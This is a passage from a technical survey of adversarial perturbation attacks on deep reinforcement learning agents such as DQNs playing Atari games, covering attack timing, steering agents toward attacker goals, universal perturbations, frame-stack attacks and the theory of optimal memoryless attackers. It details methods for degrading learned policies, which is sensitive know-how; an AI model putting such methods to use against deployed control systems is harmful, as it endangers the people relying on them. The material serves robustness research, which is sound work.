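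Small losses can still add up. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discount weights $\gamma^t$ sum to 100 over a long game, so a loss of 0.04 at every step would total 4, or about a quarter of the average state value in Seaquest. This assumes that the average gap stays at 0.04 under attack, which is doubtful. That average was measured in states the agent reached by playing normally, and an attack may lead it to states where mistakes reduce the return more. For the same reason, a guarantee about single inputs does not by itself limit the loss of return over a game.

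### How one wrong action affects later inputs

Altering one test image doesn't change which images a classifier receives next. In a game, a wrong move caused by an attack can put the agent in a worse position, where the next wrong move does more damage. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this compounding as a recurring theme in the field and contrasts it with supervised learning.

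Errors don't always compound, because the agent can often correct them. In *Stealthy and Efficient Adversarial Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2020) had to force at least two wrong moves to make an agent miss the ball in Pong or Breakout, because after only one the paddle still reached the ball in time. In the driving simulator TORCS, one wrong steering command could make the car crash, although the effect usually took a couple of steps to appear.

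Korkmaz measured how much attacks changed the situations that agents faced. At every step of an attacked game, Korkmaz recorded the action the agent would have taken on the unaltered input, then compared these actions with those taken in games without an attack. In RoadRunner, JamesBond and TimePilot the two sets were similar, which suggests that the agents still faced much the same choices. In Pong, BankHeist and CrazyClimber they differed greatly. In CrazyClimber, the attacked agent got stuck in a state that it could probably have escaped by taking almost any other action.

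The most important difference from classification is that a Q-network's actions affect the frames it receives next, so an attack can do further damage after the attacker has stopped. Researchers therefore can't use a fixed set of recorded frames to measure an attack's effect and have to run whole games under attack.

### Choosing when to attack

Some moments in a game matter much more than others, so an attacker can save effort and avoid detection by attacking only some steps. An episode of $L$ steps has $2^L$ possible choices of which steps to attack, or about $10^{30}$ for 100 steps. Lin and colleagues write the attacker's problem as minimising the agent's expected return while attacking at most $\Gamma$ steps. They call it too hard to solve directly, partly because each observation depends on everything that came before.

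They instead attack when the agent strongly prefers one action over another. For a DQN, they turn the Q-values into probabilities with the same softmax as Huang and colleagues and calculate

$$c(s) = \max_a \pi(a \mid s) - \min_a \pi(a \mid s)$$

If $c(s)$ reaches a threshold $\beta$, the attacker perturbs the input to make the agent take its least preferred action. Raising the threshold makes attacks rarer. In one Pong game, a perturbation at step 25, when the ball was far from the paddle, did not affect the reward. At step 84, when the ball was close, a perturbation made the agent move down instead of up and miss the ball.

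Lin and colleagues tested the rule on DQN and A3C agents in MsPacman, Pong, Seaquest, Qbert and ChopperCommand. They computed perturbations with the Carlini and Wagner method and stopped once the largest pixel change was below 0.007. On average, attacking 25% of the steps did as much damage as attacking all of them. The DQN agents were more vulnerable than the A3C agents in every game except Pong. Lin and colleagues suggest that stronger agents may be more robust, but the two algorithms differ in too many other ways for this comparison to confirm this.

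The rule makes more sense for a DQN than for A3C. The difference between a DQN's highest and lowest Q-values estimates how much return the agent loses when forced to take the worst action, which is one term in the performance difference formula. The softmax partly hides the size of this loss. With two actions whose Q-values differ by 0.2, $c(s)$ is about 0.10. If all the rewards were ten times larger in an otherwise identical game, the difference would be 2 and $c(s)$ would be about 0.76. A threshold that works in one game may therefore fail in another, and *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) criticises such rules because the attacker has to set the threshold by hand.

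That paper also describes attackers who follow nearly the opposite rule and attack when the Q-values are close together, to make the attack harder to notice. But such attacks do little damage per step, according to the performance difference formula. Others have used the victim's estimated state value to decide when to inject a perturbation.

Qu and colleagues found frames where the network clearly favoured one action by measuring the entropy of its action probabilities, which is how evenly the network spreads probability across actions. They defeated a DQN in Breakout by perturbing only about 1% of the frames.

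### Attacking only a few critical moments

Sun and colleagues object that the rule of Lin and colleagues depends only on the current step and not on what follows. For a DQN this is only partly fair, because a Q-value already includes all later rewards, assuming the agent plays normally from then on. The rule does leave out the combined effect of several attacked steps. In Pong, the first of two wrong moves may barely lower the expected score, because the agent could still reach the ball, while the second loses the point. An attacker who waits for a move that does serious damage may skip the first and so never get the chance to force the second.

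In Sun and colleagues' Critical Point Attack, the attacker instead plans ahead, using a model it has trained to predict the next state from the current state and action. At each step, it goes through every possible sequence of $N$ forced actions, predicts the state each would lead to a few steps later, and compares that with the state normal play would lead to. It attacks only if the predicted danger of the two states differs by more than a threshold. The attacker has to define danger separately for each task. For Pong and Breakout, Sun and colleagues multiplied the distance between paddle and ball by the probability that the ball was about to get past. For TORCS, they used the car's distance from the centre of the road.

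A second method, the Antagonist Attack, doesn't need such a definition. The attacker trains another reinforcement learning agent whose reward is the negative of the victim's. At each step, this agent decides whether to attack and which wrong action to force, but it can attack only a fixed number of times per episode.

The table shows how many steps each method needed to attack. Sun and colleagues also ran Lin and colleagues' rule on their own agents.

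| Task | Rule of Lin and colleagues | Critical Point Attack | Antagonist Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Breakout | 5 | 2 | 3 |
| TORCS | about 80 | 1 | not reported |
| Four simulated robot tasks | needs a fixed list of actions | not reported | 1 to 5 |

The results for Pong and Breakout probably refer to a single ball or life. Six steps made up 9.0% of the total in Pong, which implies a total of about 67, far fewer than in a full game. In Sun and colleagues' own tests on these two games, the older rule needed only five or six steps. That is a fairer comparison for their one or two steps than the one they make, with the 25% that Lin and colleagues reported.

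The gap was much wider in TORCS. Lin and colleagues' rule mostly chose moments when the car was on a straight road, while the Critical Point Attack chose moments near a corner, where the car was less stable. Sun and colleagues explain that the agent earned more reward on the straight and so had a stronger preference there, even though a mistake did little harm. The agent in this comparison was A3C, whose preferences are probabilities and don't directly measure how much harm a mistake would do.

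None of the attacked agents was a DQN; they used A3C, PPO and DDPG, an algorithm for continuous actions such as steering angles. The approach should still work on DQNs, since it only requires the attacker to force chosen actions, and the iterated attacks of Ali and colleagues almost always did this to undefended DQNs. Planning is more demanding. The prediction models used about 20 million frames collected while the victim was training, and in the Atari games they predicted the contents of the console's memory rather than the screen.

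Later work applies this kind of planning to attacks on teams of agents. *Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses stored experience to predict how much an attack over several steps would lower the Q-values. The attacker is most likely to start when the predicted drop is largest.

### Steering the agent towards a goal

An attacker can choose which wrong label a classifier gives. With a DQN, the attacker can also choose where the agent ends up or what it tries to achieve. These goals have no counterpart when a classifier labels separate images, because its output for one image doesn't affect the next input.

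Lin and colleagues lured agents to a chosen state with their "enchanting attack". The attacker trains a model to predict future video frames from a sequence of actions. To plan a route, the attacker samples 2,000 action sequences, keeps the 400 predicted to end closest to the target, and draws new sequences similar to those, repeating this several times. The attacker then perturbs the current input so that the agent takes the first action of the best sequence, and plans again after the agent acts, in case it did something else.

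With targets fewer than 40 steps away, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in three of the five games. It did worse in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model was less accurate. Lin and colleagues created the targets by letting the agent take random actions from a saved point in the game, so every target was reachable, but they did not choose any for being dangerous. They counted an attempt as successful if the final image was close enough to the target image. The results show that short-range steering can work, but the experiments did not measure how often an attacker could cause a particular accident.

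Tretschk and colleagues attacked eight DQNs trained to win at Pong, giving the attacker a different reward. The attacker earned one point whenever the ball hit the middle fifth of the opponent's edge of the screen, whether or not the opponent returned it.

The attacker places a second neural network in front of the victim to produce the perturbations, and treats the two networks as a single DQN. The attacker trains this combined network on the new reward with the usual DQN algorithm, but changes only the perturbation network's weights. Training needs the victim's gradients, and the attacker has to repeat it if the victim's weights change. Once trained, the perturbation network needs no gradient calculations during play.

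The $L_2$ limit in the main experiment was about 2.8 for the whole frame stack. Spread evenly, this would change each pixel by about 0.017, or four grey levels. The changes were visible, but Tretschk and colleagues judge that they would not bother a human player. Without an attack, the victim DQNs scored about 100 points on the attacker's reward by accident over 40,000 frames. Under attack, they scored as well as DQNs trained from the start to hit the middle.

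The victims behaved as if they had learned another task, although their weights never changed. However, the test covers only one alternative reward, which is closely related to the original because an agent has to return the ball to earn either. The two goals do differ, since DQNs trained to hit the middle played poorly by the normal rules. It is uncertain whether an attacker could impose a reward that requires skills the victim never learned.

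A simpler version used an ordinary targeted attack of the kind developed for classifiers. At each step, a separate DQN trained on the attacker's reward chose an action, and the attack used FGSM to try to make the victim take it. On five of the victims, FGSM succeeded 86% to 95% of the time, and the results were about as good as with the perturbation network. On the other three, which had trained for more than twice as long, FGSM succeeded only 49% to 61% of the time and the attack earned much less of the attacker's reward. The long-term goal has no equivalent in image classification, but an attacker can pursue it through a series of ordinary targeted attacks. The attacker's new decision problem is choosing the sequence of targets.

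### Speed and similar inputs

An attacker can spend any amount of time perturbing a stored photograph, but must perturb a game agent's observations while the game continues. Tekgul (2021), in *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, objects that earlier attacks were either too slow to use during play or had to alter observations already stored in the agent's memory. The time limit is a difference of degree, since someone attacking a speech recognition system must also keep up with live input. *ROOM* (2022) reviews several attacks on audio and other streaming inputs that address this problem, for example by training a network to generate each perturbation in a single pass.

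Successive inputs to a DQN are also very similar, because they share three of their four frames and the new frame usually differs only slightly from the others. Speech has the same kind of continuity, but a classifier's test images are usually unrelated. Similarity between successive inputs could let an attacker reuse earlier work. Lin and colleagues criticise the attack of Huang and colleagues for ignoring this similarity and computing every perturbation from scratch. *Advantage-based Temporal Attack in Reinforcement Learning* also criticises more recent methods because their successive perturbations have little connection with one another.

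### What carries over from classifiers

Much of what researchers know about attacking classifiers applies to DQNs unchanged. Attackers compute gradients the same way, and both Lin and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used the Carlini and Wagner attack, designed for classifiers, to force actions. Wu and colleagues trace attacks on observations directly to the weaknesses of networks trained by supervised learning. Huang and colleagues found that perturbations also transfer between agents, much as they do between classifiers.

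Korkmaz gives further evidence that the vulnerability lies in what the networks learn from images. In experiments with double DQNs in six Atari games, Korkmaz computed a perturbation in one randomly chosen state and added it to every input of a different episode. In another test, the perturbation came from a different game. The perturbation was small enough that random noise with the same $L_2$ norm had little effect.

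Korkmaz reports the damage as an impact score:

$$\text{Impact} = \frac{\text{normal score} - \text{score under attack}}{\text{normal score} - \text{score with the worst action at every step}}$$

An impact of 0 means no damage, and 1 means the agent did as badly as if it had always taken the worst action. The table shows results for the elastic-net attack, a variant of the Carlini and Wagner attack that concentrates the change on fewer pixels. Each figure is an average over ten episodes.

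| Game | New perturbation for every state | One perturbation, same game | One perturbation, another game | Random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| RoadRunner | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.82 | 0.03 |
| JamesBond | 0.10 | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.04 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.05 |
| TimePilot | 0.82 | 0.52 | 0.31 | 0.03 |
| Pong | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.05 |

A single perturbation did serious damage in all six games, even when it was taken from a different game. Korkmaz attributes this to non-robust features, an idea from classifier research. These are image patterns that help a network predict well but that a tiny change can alter. If agents in different games learn to rely on similar patterns, the same perturbation can mislead them all. In CrazyClimber, 71% of the changed actions shifted towards the same action, which fits the idea that the perturbation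 resembles a pattern the network associates with that action.

Agents trained to resist attacks were vulnerable to the same perturbations. Korkmaz applied perturbations from ordinary double DQNs to agents trained with a well-known form of adversarial training. When both agents had learned the same game, the impact was 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Perturbations from other games had impacts of 0.55, 0.24 and 0.66 in those three games, respectively.

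However, the evidence that games share sensitive directions depends on the attack. With the standard Carlini and Wagner attack, perturbations from another game had an impact of 0.92 in RoadRunner and 0.97 in Pong. In BankHeist, CrazyClimber and TimePilot, their impact was at most 0.04, no more than that of random noise. Some sensitive directions are common to several games, but an attacker can't count on every method finding one from every state.

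The JamesBond results also show why harm to a DQN depends on the whole sequence of actions. A single fixed perturbation had an impact of 0.61, compared with 0.10 for a new perturbation for every state. The new perturbations pushed the agent towards a different action each time, while the fixed one kept pushing it towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear the obstacles.

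## When earlier observations can help an attacker

If the victim's weights no longer change, the attacker faces a Markov decision process of its own. Its best strategy then needs only the current state, not a record of the game so far, even though the harm from an attack depends on the whole sequence of actions it causes. The assumptions behind this argument often fail for a DQN that plays from images, and each failure makes a particular part of the past useful.

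### The attacker's decision process

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) calls this setting a state-adversarial Markov decision process. It is an ordinary Markov decision process with one addition, a set $B(s)$ of the states that the attacker may show the victim in place of the true state $s$. For a DQN, $B(s)$ would contain every input within epsilon of the real one. At each step the attacker picks a state $\hat{s}$ from $B(s)$, and the victim acts as if it were in $\hat{s}$. The game then continues from $s$, because the attacker has changed only the victim's input.

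For a fixed victim policy $\pi$, the attacker's choice of $\hat{s}$ plays the role of an action. It determines the probabilities of the next state and the attacker's expected reward, which is the negative of the victim's:

$$\hat{p}(s' \mid s, \hat{s}) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, p(s' \mid s, a), \qquad \hat{r}(s,\hat{s}) = -\sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s})\, r(s,a)$$

Russo and Proutiere had already set up the problem this way in *Optimal Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2019). They restrict the attacker to perturbations within the limit. Zhang and colleagues get the same effect by giving larger perturbations a reward so low that no optimal attacker would choose one.

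Let $W(s)$ be the lowest expected return that the attacker can force from state $s$. It satisfies a Bellman equation with a minimum over perturbations where the victim's own equation has a maximum over actions:

$$W(s) = \min_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_a \pi(a \mid \hat{s}) \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s') \Big]$$

An attacker that knows the game and the policy can start with any guess for $W$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$, so the guesses converge to the true values.

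The equation becomes simpler for a DQN, which always takes the action with the highest Q-value. A perturbation then matters only through the action it triggers. If $A_\epsilon(s)$ is the set of actions that some allowed perturbation can trigger in state $s$, then

$$W(s) = \min_{a \in A_\epsilon(s)} \Big[ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s,a)\, W(s') \Big]$$

In an Atari game, the attacker is therefore in effect choosing among at most 18 actions, even though it can adjust thousands of pixel values. Russo and Proutiere point out that this lets an attacker save storage during training by recording the victim's action instead of the whole perturbed input.

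### Why a record of the game adds nothing

Suppose an attacker bases each perturbation on everything that has happened so far. Once the current state and the perturbation are given, the earlier history has no effect on the next reward or the next state. Since $W(s_t)$ is a minimum over all allowed perturbations, every possible choice satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r_t + \gamma W(s_{t+1}) \mid \text{history} \,\right] \ge W(s_t)$$

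Multiplying by $\gamma^t$ and adding up all the steps cancels every $W$ except the first, much as in the proof of the performance difference lemma. What remains is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\right] \ge W(s_0)$$

No attacker can push the expected return below $W(s_0)$, however much it remembers. An attacker that always picks the minimising perturbation turns each inequality into an equality and reaches $W(s_0)$ exactly, using only the current state and no randomisation.

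Zhang and colleagues assume a memoryless attacker and leave the formal analysis of other attackers to future work. In *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023) state for attacks of every kind that an optimal attacker does not need to remember earlier steps. Their attacker sees the state, observation, action and reward in turn, and can forget all four when the step ends. *Balancing detectability and performance of attacks on the control channel* (2021) gives the same result for attackers that replace the victim's actions instead of its inputs. The same memoryless attack is also the most damaging one from every starting state, which matches the definition of an optimal attacker in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021).

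A small example from Zhang and colleagues has three states and two actions. The second action earns a point in state 1, the first action earns a point in states 2 and 3, and the wrong action earns nothing. With $\gamma = 0.99$, an agent that always acts correctly has an expected return of 100. The attacker may show any state in place of any other. If it shows state 2 when the true state is 1, and state 1 when the true state is 2 or 3, the agent chooses wrongly every time and scores 0. Rewards are never negative, so no attack can reduce the return further than this lookup table, which has one entry for each true state.

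The result also extends guarantees that researchers prove only for memoryless attackers. Zhang and colleagues show that the loss of return is at most $\alpha$ times the largest change that an allowed perturbation can make to the victim's action probabilities, with

$$\alpha = 2\left[1 + \frac{\gamma}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right] \max |r|$$

Under the same premises, this bound also holds for attackers with memory, but it is of little use for a DQN. If a perturbation changes a DQN's action in even one state, the change in probabilities reaches its maximum of 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the bound is then 19,802 times the largest reward, whereas the loss can never exceed 200 times that reward.

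### How much planning gains over greedy attacks

Russo and Proutiere compared attackers that solve this decision process with attackers that treat each input separately. Their smallest test used a 6-by-6 grid in which the agent loses a point per step until it reaches one of two corners. The attacker can make the agent's position appear one square away from where it is. Under the exact optimal attack, the agent never finished from 27 of the 34 starting squares. It never finished from 26 under an attack modelled on the worst-action method of Pattanaik and colleagues, and from 10 under one modelled on the method of Huang and colleagues. None of these attackers used memory, so the differences come entirely from how they chose their perturbations.

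Larger tasks cannot be solved exactly, so Russo and Proutiere trained a network to produce the perturbations. They used DDPG because the output is a list of continuous values. They trained each attack against one agent with a limit of 0.05 and tested it on three agents. The table shows how much return the agents lost, with the gradient attack of Pattanaik and colleagues for comparison.

| Task | Victim | Gradient attack, average of all agents | Learned attack, agent used in training | Learned attack, average of all agents |
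|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | DQN | 14.5% | 49.9% | 28.5% |
| Cartpole | DQN | 5.3% | 16.5% | 16.8% |
| MountainCar, continuous actions | DDPG | 1.5% | 10.4% | 11.0% |
| LunarLander, continuous actions | DDPG | gain of 1.3% | 17.9% | 11.8% |

The learned attack did more damage in every task. Russo and Proutiere also say that it generalises well to other agents, but in MountainCar the damage fell by nearly half when they averaged it over all three agents.

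They call these attacks optimal, but the trained networks do not necessarily reach that goal. In a separate MountainCar test, the average score was −103 without an attack, −135 under the gradient attack and −163 under a learned attack. It fell to −174 when the learned attacker also used the victim's gradients to decide which perturbations to try during training. The process was the same for both learned attacks, so the first had missed the optimum.

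In Pong, the attacker was itself a DQN, and its input was four numbers: the two coordinates of the ball and the vertical positions of the two paddles. At each step it could change one of these by a single pixel, which redrew one object slightly out of place in the newest frame. After 500 training episodes, the victim's score had fallen from the maximum almost to the minimum. Russo and Proutiere describe the four numbers as fully representing the state, but they don't include the direction of the ball or the attacker's changes to the three earlier frames. That information could in principle have helped the attacker, but only very slightly, because the victim already scored close to the minimum.

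### The premises of the argument

The proof needs four things to be true:

- The attacker knows the full state of the game.
- The victim keeps no memory beyond that state.
- The perturbation limit applies to each step separately.
- The attacker can find the best perturbation for every state.

When one of these assumptions fails, earlier observations can help the attacker. Often the attacker only has to add a few numbers to its description of the state. The proof then works again, and the attacker doesn't need the rest of the history.

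### Hidden parts of the game

An attacker that sees only the screen may not know the full state. In Pong, for example, it has to keep the previous frame to work out the ball's direction. Some experiments use "sticky actions", where the environment sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. The previous action is then also part of the state.

Other hidden facts take longer to work out, such as the position of an enemy that left the screen some time ago. The attacker can then keep a belief, meaning a probability for each possible state, and update it after each action $a_t$ and new observation $o_{t+1}$:

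$$b_{t+1}(s') \;\propto\; O(o_{t+1} \mid s') \sum_s p(s' \mid s, a_t)\, b_t(s)$$

Here $O(o \mid s')$ is the probability of observation $o$ in state $s'$. The sum predicts the next state from the old belief, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states that fit the new observation. The belief contains everything in the history that is relevant to the true state, so the attacker can discard the observations after using them to update the belief. For a real game, though, the belief may be far too large to store, and a network with an internal memory is a practical substitute.

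The attacker needs hidden facts about the game mainly to choose which action to cause, because they help it judge whether an action would do any damage. To trigger the chosen action in a DQN, it needs only the network and the exact input that the network is about to receive.

### Attacking the stack and attacking the newest frame

The frame stack is part of the victim's input, but an attacker that alters frames as they arrive must treat it as the victim's memory, because three of the stack's four frames were already there before the current step and may contain old perturbations. The attacker's access determines what it can do about those frames.

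The usual terms are confusing because papers use them differently. McMahan and colleagues use "state attack" for an attack that changes the game itself, for example by moving the agent to another square, and "perceived-state attack" for one that changes only the victim's input. *Targeted Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents through Adversarial Observations* (Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin, 2019) uses "attacking the state" for changes to the agent's frame stack. Here, a "stack attack" changes all four frames at the network's input, and an "observation attack" changes only the newest frame as it arrives.

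The version of FGSM that Huang and colleagues use is a stack attack, because it computes a derivative for every input of the network. Hussenot and colleagues object that it requires manipulating the agent's memory, which is a stronger assumption than white-box access. An attacker who knows the weights can calculate the ideal change to a stored frame, but still needs write access to the agent's memory to make that change. Tekgul therefore allows the attacker to read the agent's memory but not to alter it, and argues that an attacker with write access could replace the contents and would not need subtle perturbations.

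Hussenot and colleagues note that stack attacks can also break the perturbation limit, depending on the software, because the attacker perturbs each frame four times. If the program writes each altered stack back into memory, the changes to a single frame can add up to $4\epsilon$, whereas every change stays within $\epsilon$ if the program alters only a temporary copy.

In the observation attack by Hussenot and colleagues, the attacker differentiates the loss with respect to the newest frame only. The attacker leaves the victim's three older frames unchanged, including the perturbations added at earlier steps. Such attacks still cut an agent's score in Space Invaders by more than half.

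### How perturbations build up in the stack

An observation attack has less immediate effect than a stack attack. In the earlier illustration, the attacker had to overcome a gap of 0.2. Changing the whole stack moved the gap by 0.28, while changing only the newest frame moved it by 0.07. However, each altered frame stays in the stack for four decisions, so up to four perturbations can affect the same decision.

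Let $\eta_t$ be the perturbation that the attacker adds to the frame at step $t$. Let $g_t^{(j)}$ be the list of derivatives that show how each pixel of the frame from $j$ steps ago would help to close the gap at step $t$. Under the linear approximation, the gap moves by

$$\sum_{j=0}^{3} \langle g_t^{(j)}, \eta_{t-j} \rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. At step $t$ the attacker can choose only $\eta_t$. It fixed the other three terms earlier, when it may have been aiming at something else.

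How much the older perturbations help depends on whether they still push in the right direction. An agreement score between −1 and 1 can measure this. A score of 1 means an old perturbation works as well as the ideal one for its present position, 0 means it has no net effect, and a negative score means it works against the attacker. The table continues the illustration, assuming that all four frames have equal influence and that the three older ones have the same score.

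| Agreement of older frames | 1st decision | 2nd decision | 3rd decision | 4th decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| −1/3 | 0.07 | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0 |

With perfect agreement, the observation attack overcomes the gap of 0.2 at the third decision and is as strong as the stack attack from the fourth. With an agreement of 0.5, it never succeeds, because success requires an average agreement above about 0.61. If every pixel had the same influence, the old perturbations would need the right sign on about 81% of pixels to reach that threshold.

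Agreement can be poor because the objects on the screen have moved, so that the network is now sensitive to different pixels. It can also be poor because the network compares frames to detect motion. Consider a unit in the network that subtracts a weighted sum of the previous frame from the same weighted sum of the newest one, with weights $w$. If the attacker adds an identical pattern to both frames, the pattern cancels out. In general, an observation attack changes the unit's output by $\langle w, \eta_t - \eta_{t-1} \rangle$, and adding this up over a game gives

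$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \langle w, \eta_t - \eta_{t-1} \rangle = \langle w, \eta_T - \eta_0 \rangle \le 2\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$$

The pushes on this unit add up to at most $2\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$ in either direction, however long the game lasts. A stack attack can push the unit by that amount at every decision by adding a pattern to the newest frame and subtracting it from the older one.

An observation attacker can still prepare for one important step. While little is at stake, it keeps the unit's least favourable pattern on the screen, then switches to the opposite pattern at the important step. This shifts the unit by $2\epsilon\lVert w\rVert_1$, twice as much as if the earlier frame had been clean. An attacker that considers only the current step would have no reason to do this.

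A real DQN contains both units that respond to position and units that respond to motion, so its behaviour should lie somewhere between these cases. Tekgul uses similar averaging in one of two versions of an attack. The first version computes a separate perturbation for each position in the stack, and the second uses the average of the gradients at the four positions to compute one perturbation for all of them. That average is close to zero wherever the gradients point in opposite directions. The first version makes full use of each position, but a frame's perturbation would have to change as the frame moves through the stack, which is impossible for an attacker that can only alter frames on arrival.

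### Three frames are enough

The attacker's problem becomes memoryless again if its description of the state includes the older frames as the victim holds them. McMahan and colleagues prove this for any victim with a finite memory. They add the contents of that memory to the attacker's state and update it with the altered observation, since that is what the victim stores. For the frame stack, the enlarged state is

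$$z_t = (s_t,\, \tilde{o}_{t-3},\, \tilde{o}_{t-2},\, \tilde{o}_{t-1})$$

where $\tilde{o}$ marks a frame that includes its perturbation. Once the attacker chooses $\eta_t$, the probabilities of $z_{t+1}$ depend on nothing earlier, so the proof applies with $z$ in place of $s$.

The best observation attack is therefore history-conditioned, meaning that its perturbation depends on earlier frames or perturbations as well as the current input. It needs only three steps of history, or 21,168 pixel values. An attacker who can read the stack can get these values from it, and one who can't can save the last three altered frames. Anything older has left the stack and can affect the game only through the state it led to.

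A recurrent victim's memory can retain traces of much older frames. An attacker that knows the victim's weights can compute this memory from the frames it has delivered, and then no longer needs the frames themselves. The learned attacks of Russo and Proutiere had no access to the memory, which may partly explain why their recurrent agents had smaller losses, 16.8% in MountainCar and 14.5% in Cartpole.

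### Limits that span several steps

If the limit covers a whole episode, the attacker must track how much it has already used. Lin and colleagues capped the number of steps an attacker could attack. In *Manipulating Neural Policies with Adversarial Observations*, Hussenot, Geist and Pietquin suggest, as future work, giving the attacker a norm budget for the whole episode, which it could save or use for strong attacks when needed.

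Either kind of budget adds a single number to the state. Let $k$ be the number of attacks left and $a^*$ the victim's normal action. The lowest return that the attacker can force is then

$$W(s,k) = \min\Big\{\, r(s,a^*) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,W(s',k),\;\; \min_{a \in A_\epsilon(s)} \big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\,W(s',k-1) \,\big] \Big\}$$

The first option is to wait and the second is to attack. With no attacks left, $W(s,0)$ is the victim's normal value.

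The best choice in a given state can depend on $k$. Suppose an attack now would lower the victim's score by 0.3 points, and there is a 50% chance of one later opportunity to lower it by a full point. Ignoring discounting, an attacker with one attack left should wait, because the later opportunity would lower the score by 0.5 points on average. With two left, it should attack now, because it will still have one for later. The attacker needs to know how many attacks remain, but not when or where it used the others.

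The same reasoning applies to other limits that connect one step to the next. If the perturbation may change only slightly between frames, to avoid flicker, the attacker must remember the previous perturbation. If a detector adds up suspicious signs and raises an alarm at a threshold, the attacker needs the running total or an estimate of it. If the episode has a fixed length, the number of steps left becomes part of the state, because an attacker near the end has no reason to save anything for later.

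### Problems too large to solve

The proof shows that a best memoryless attack exists, but not that an attacker can find it. McMahan and colleagues prove that an attacker can compute it in time polynomial in the size of the game, and they demonstrate this on a 10-by-10 grid with pools of lava. The attacker could change the agent's perceived position in only two regions of the grid, but this lowered the return from 3 to −100. With image inputs, however, the number of possible 8-bit frame stacks has about 68,000 digits, so even an algorithm whose running time is polynomial in the number of states is useless.

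An attacker on an Atari agent therefore has to learn from experience, and stored observations are most generally useful for this purpose. *Adversarial Policies* (2019) describes the same situation for attackers that control an opponent in a two-player game. It treats the fixed victim as part of the attacker's environment, so an attacker that doesn't know the victim's policy has to learn how that environment will respond. Russo and Proutiere used their 500 Pong episodes for this kind of learning. Recorded play can also help an attacker imitate a hidden network or predict how the game will develop. In all these cases, the attacker uses past observations to build the attack, but the finished attack may need only the current state.

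Limited computing time gives the attacker another reason to use the past. The optimal strategy assigns a perturbation to each state, but the proof does not account for the time needed to calculate it. Because consecutive frames differ only slightly, an attacker with a few milliseconds per frame might do better by starting its calculation from the previous frame's perturbation. With unlimited time, this would give no advantage.

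When an attacker with memory beats FGSM, its advantage may come from planning, longer training or a better loss, none of which requires memory during play. FGSM is memoryless, but the grid results of Russo and Proutiere suggest that it is far from the best memoryless attack. A fair test of memory would give two attackers the same training, access and perturbation limit, but let only one use earlier observations.

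## Reusing a perturbation computed from earlier frames

An attacker can save most of its computing time by calculating a perturbation on frames it has already seen and adding it unchanged to later ones. This often works on DQNs because successive frames are similar. It also requires fewer queries to the agent and, in some versions, removes the need to alter the agent's memory. At the same perturbation limit, though, a reused perturbation usually does no more damage than computing a new one for every frame, and sometimes does much less.

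### Why an old perturbation can still work

Let $g_t$ be the gradient of the attacker's loss at step $t$. Under the linear approximation, a new FGSM perturbation raises the loss by $\epsilon\lVert g_t\rVert_1$. If the attacker instead adds the perturbation it computed at an earlier step $u$, the loss rises by only a fraction of this amount:

$$\rho = \frac{\langle g_t, \operatorname{sign}(g_u)\rangle}{\lVert g_t\rVert_1}$$

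This is the agreement score from the discussion of the frame stack, applied to the whole input. Each input value raises the score if its derivative still has the same sign and lowers it if the sign has changed.

In the earlier Pong illustration, the action gap was 0.2, and a new perturbation of the whole stack moved it by 0.28. An old perturbation would still change the action if $\rho$ were above about 0.71. If all inputs had equal influence, about 85% of the derivatives would need to keep their sign. Doubling $\epsilon$ would lower that requirement to about 68%, so an attacker can make up for an outdated perturbation by using a larger one.

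An attacker with $k$ saved inputs can also look for one perturbation that works on all of them. The perturbation that most raises the average loss, by the same derivation as for FGSM, is

$$\eta = \epsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\!\left(\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} g_i\right)$$

A derivative that keeps changing sign from frame to frame averages close to zero. The average remains large where the derivative stays the same, as it might in a fixed part of the screen, and the perturbation there is more likely to work on the next frame too.

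The score $\rho$ is at most 1, so under the linear approximation a reused perturbation is never stronger on a single input than one computed for that input. It could still lower the return more over a whole game, because the perturbation that changes the most actions may not be the one that reduces the return most.

### Computing a new perturbation every tenth frame

Kos and Song (2017) ran an early test of reuse in *Delving into Adversarial Attacks on Deep Policies*. They attacked an A3C agent, not a DQN, that played Pong from grey frames of only 42 by 42 pixels. They used FGSM with an $\epsilon$ of 0.001 and, like Huang and colleagues, pushed the agent away from its preferred action.

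They compared two attacks that compute a perturbation only once every ten frames. In the first, the attacker perturbed that one frame and left the next nine alone, which was not particularly effective. In the second, the attacker also added the same perturbation to the next nine frames. This was as effective as computing a new perturbation for every frame and needed a tenth of the gradient calculations.

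The attack therefore had to apply perturbations often, but it could reuse earlier ones. However, the result covers only one game and one algorithm, and a Pong score can't go below −21. If both attacks brought the agent close to that minimum, the test could not reveal a small loss of strength from reuse.

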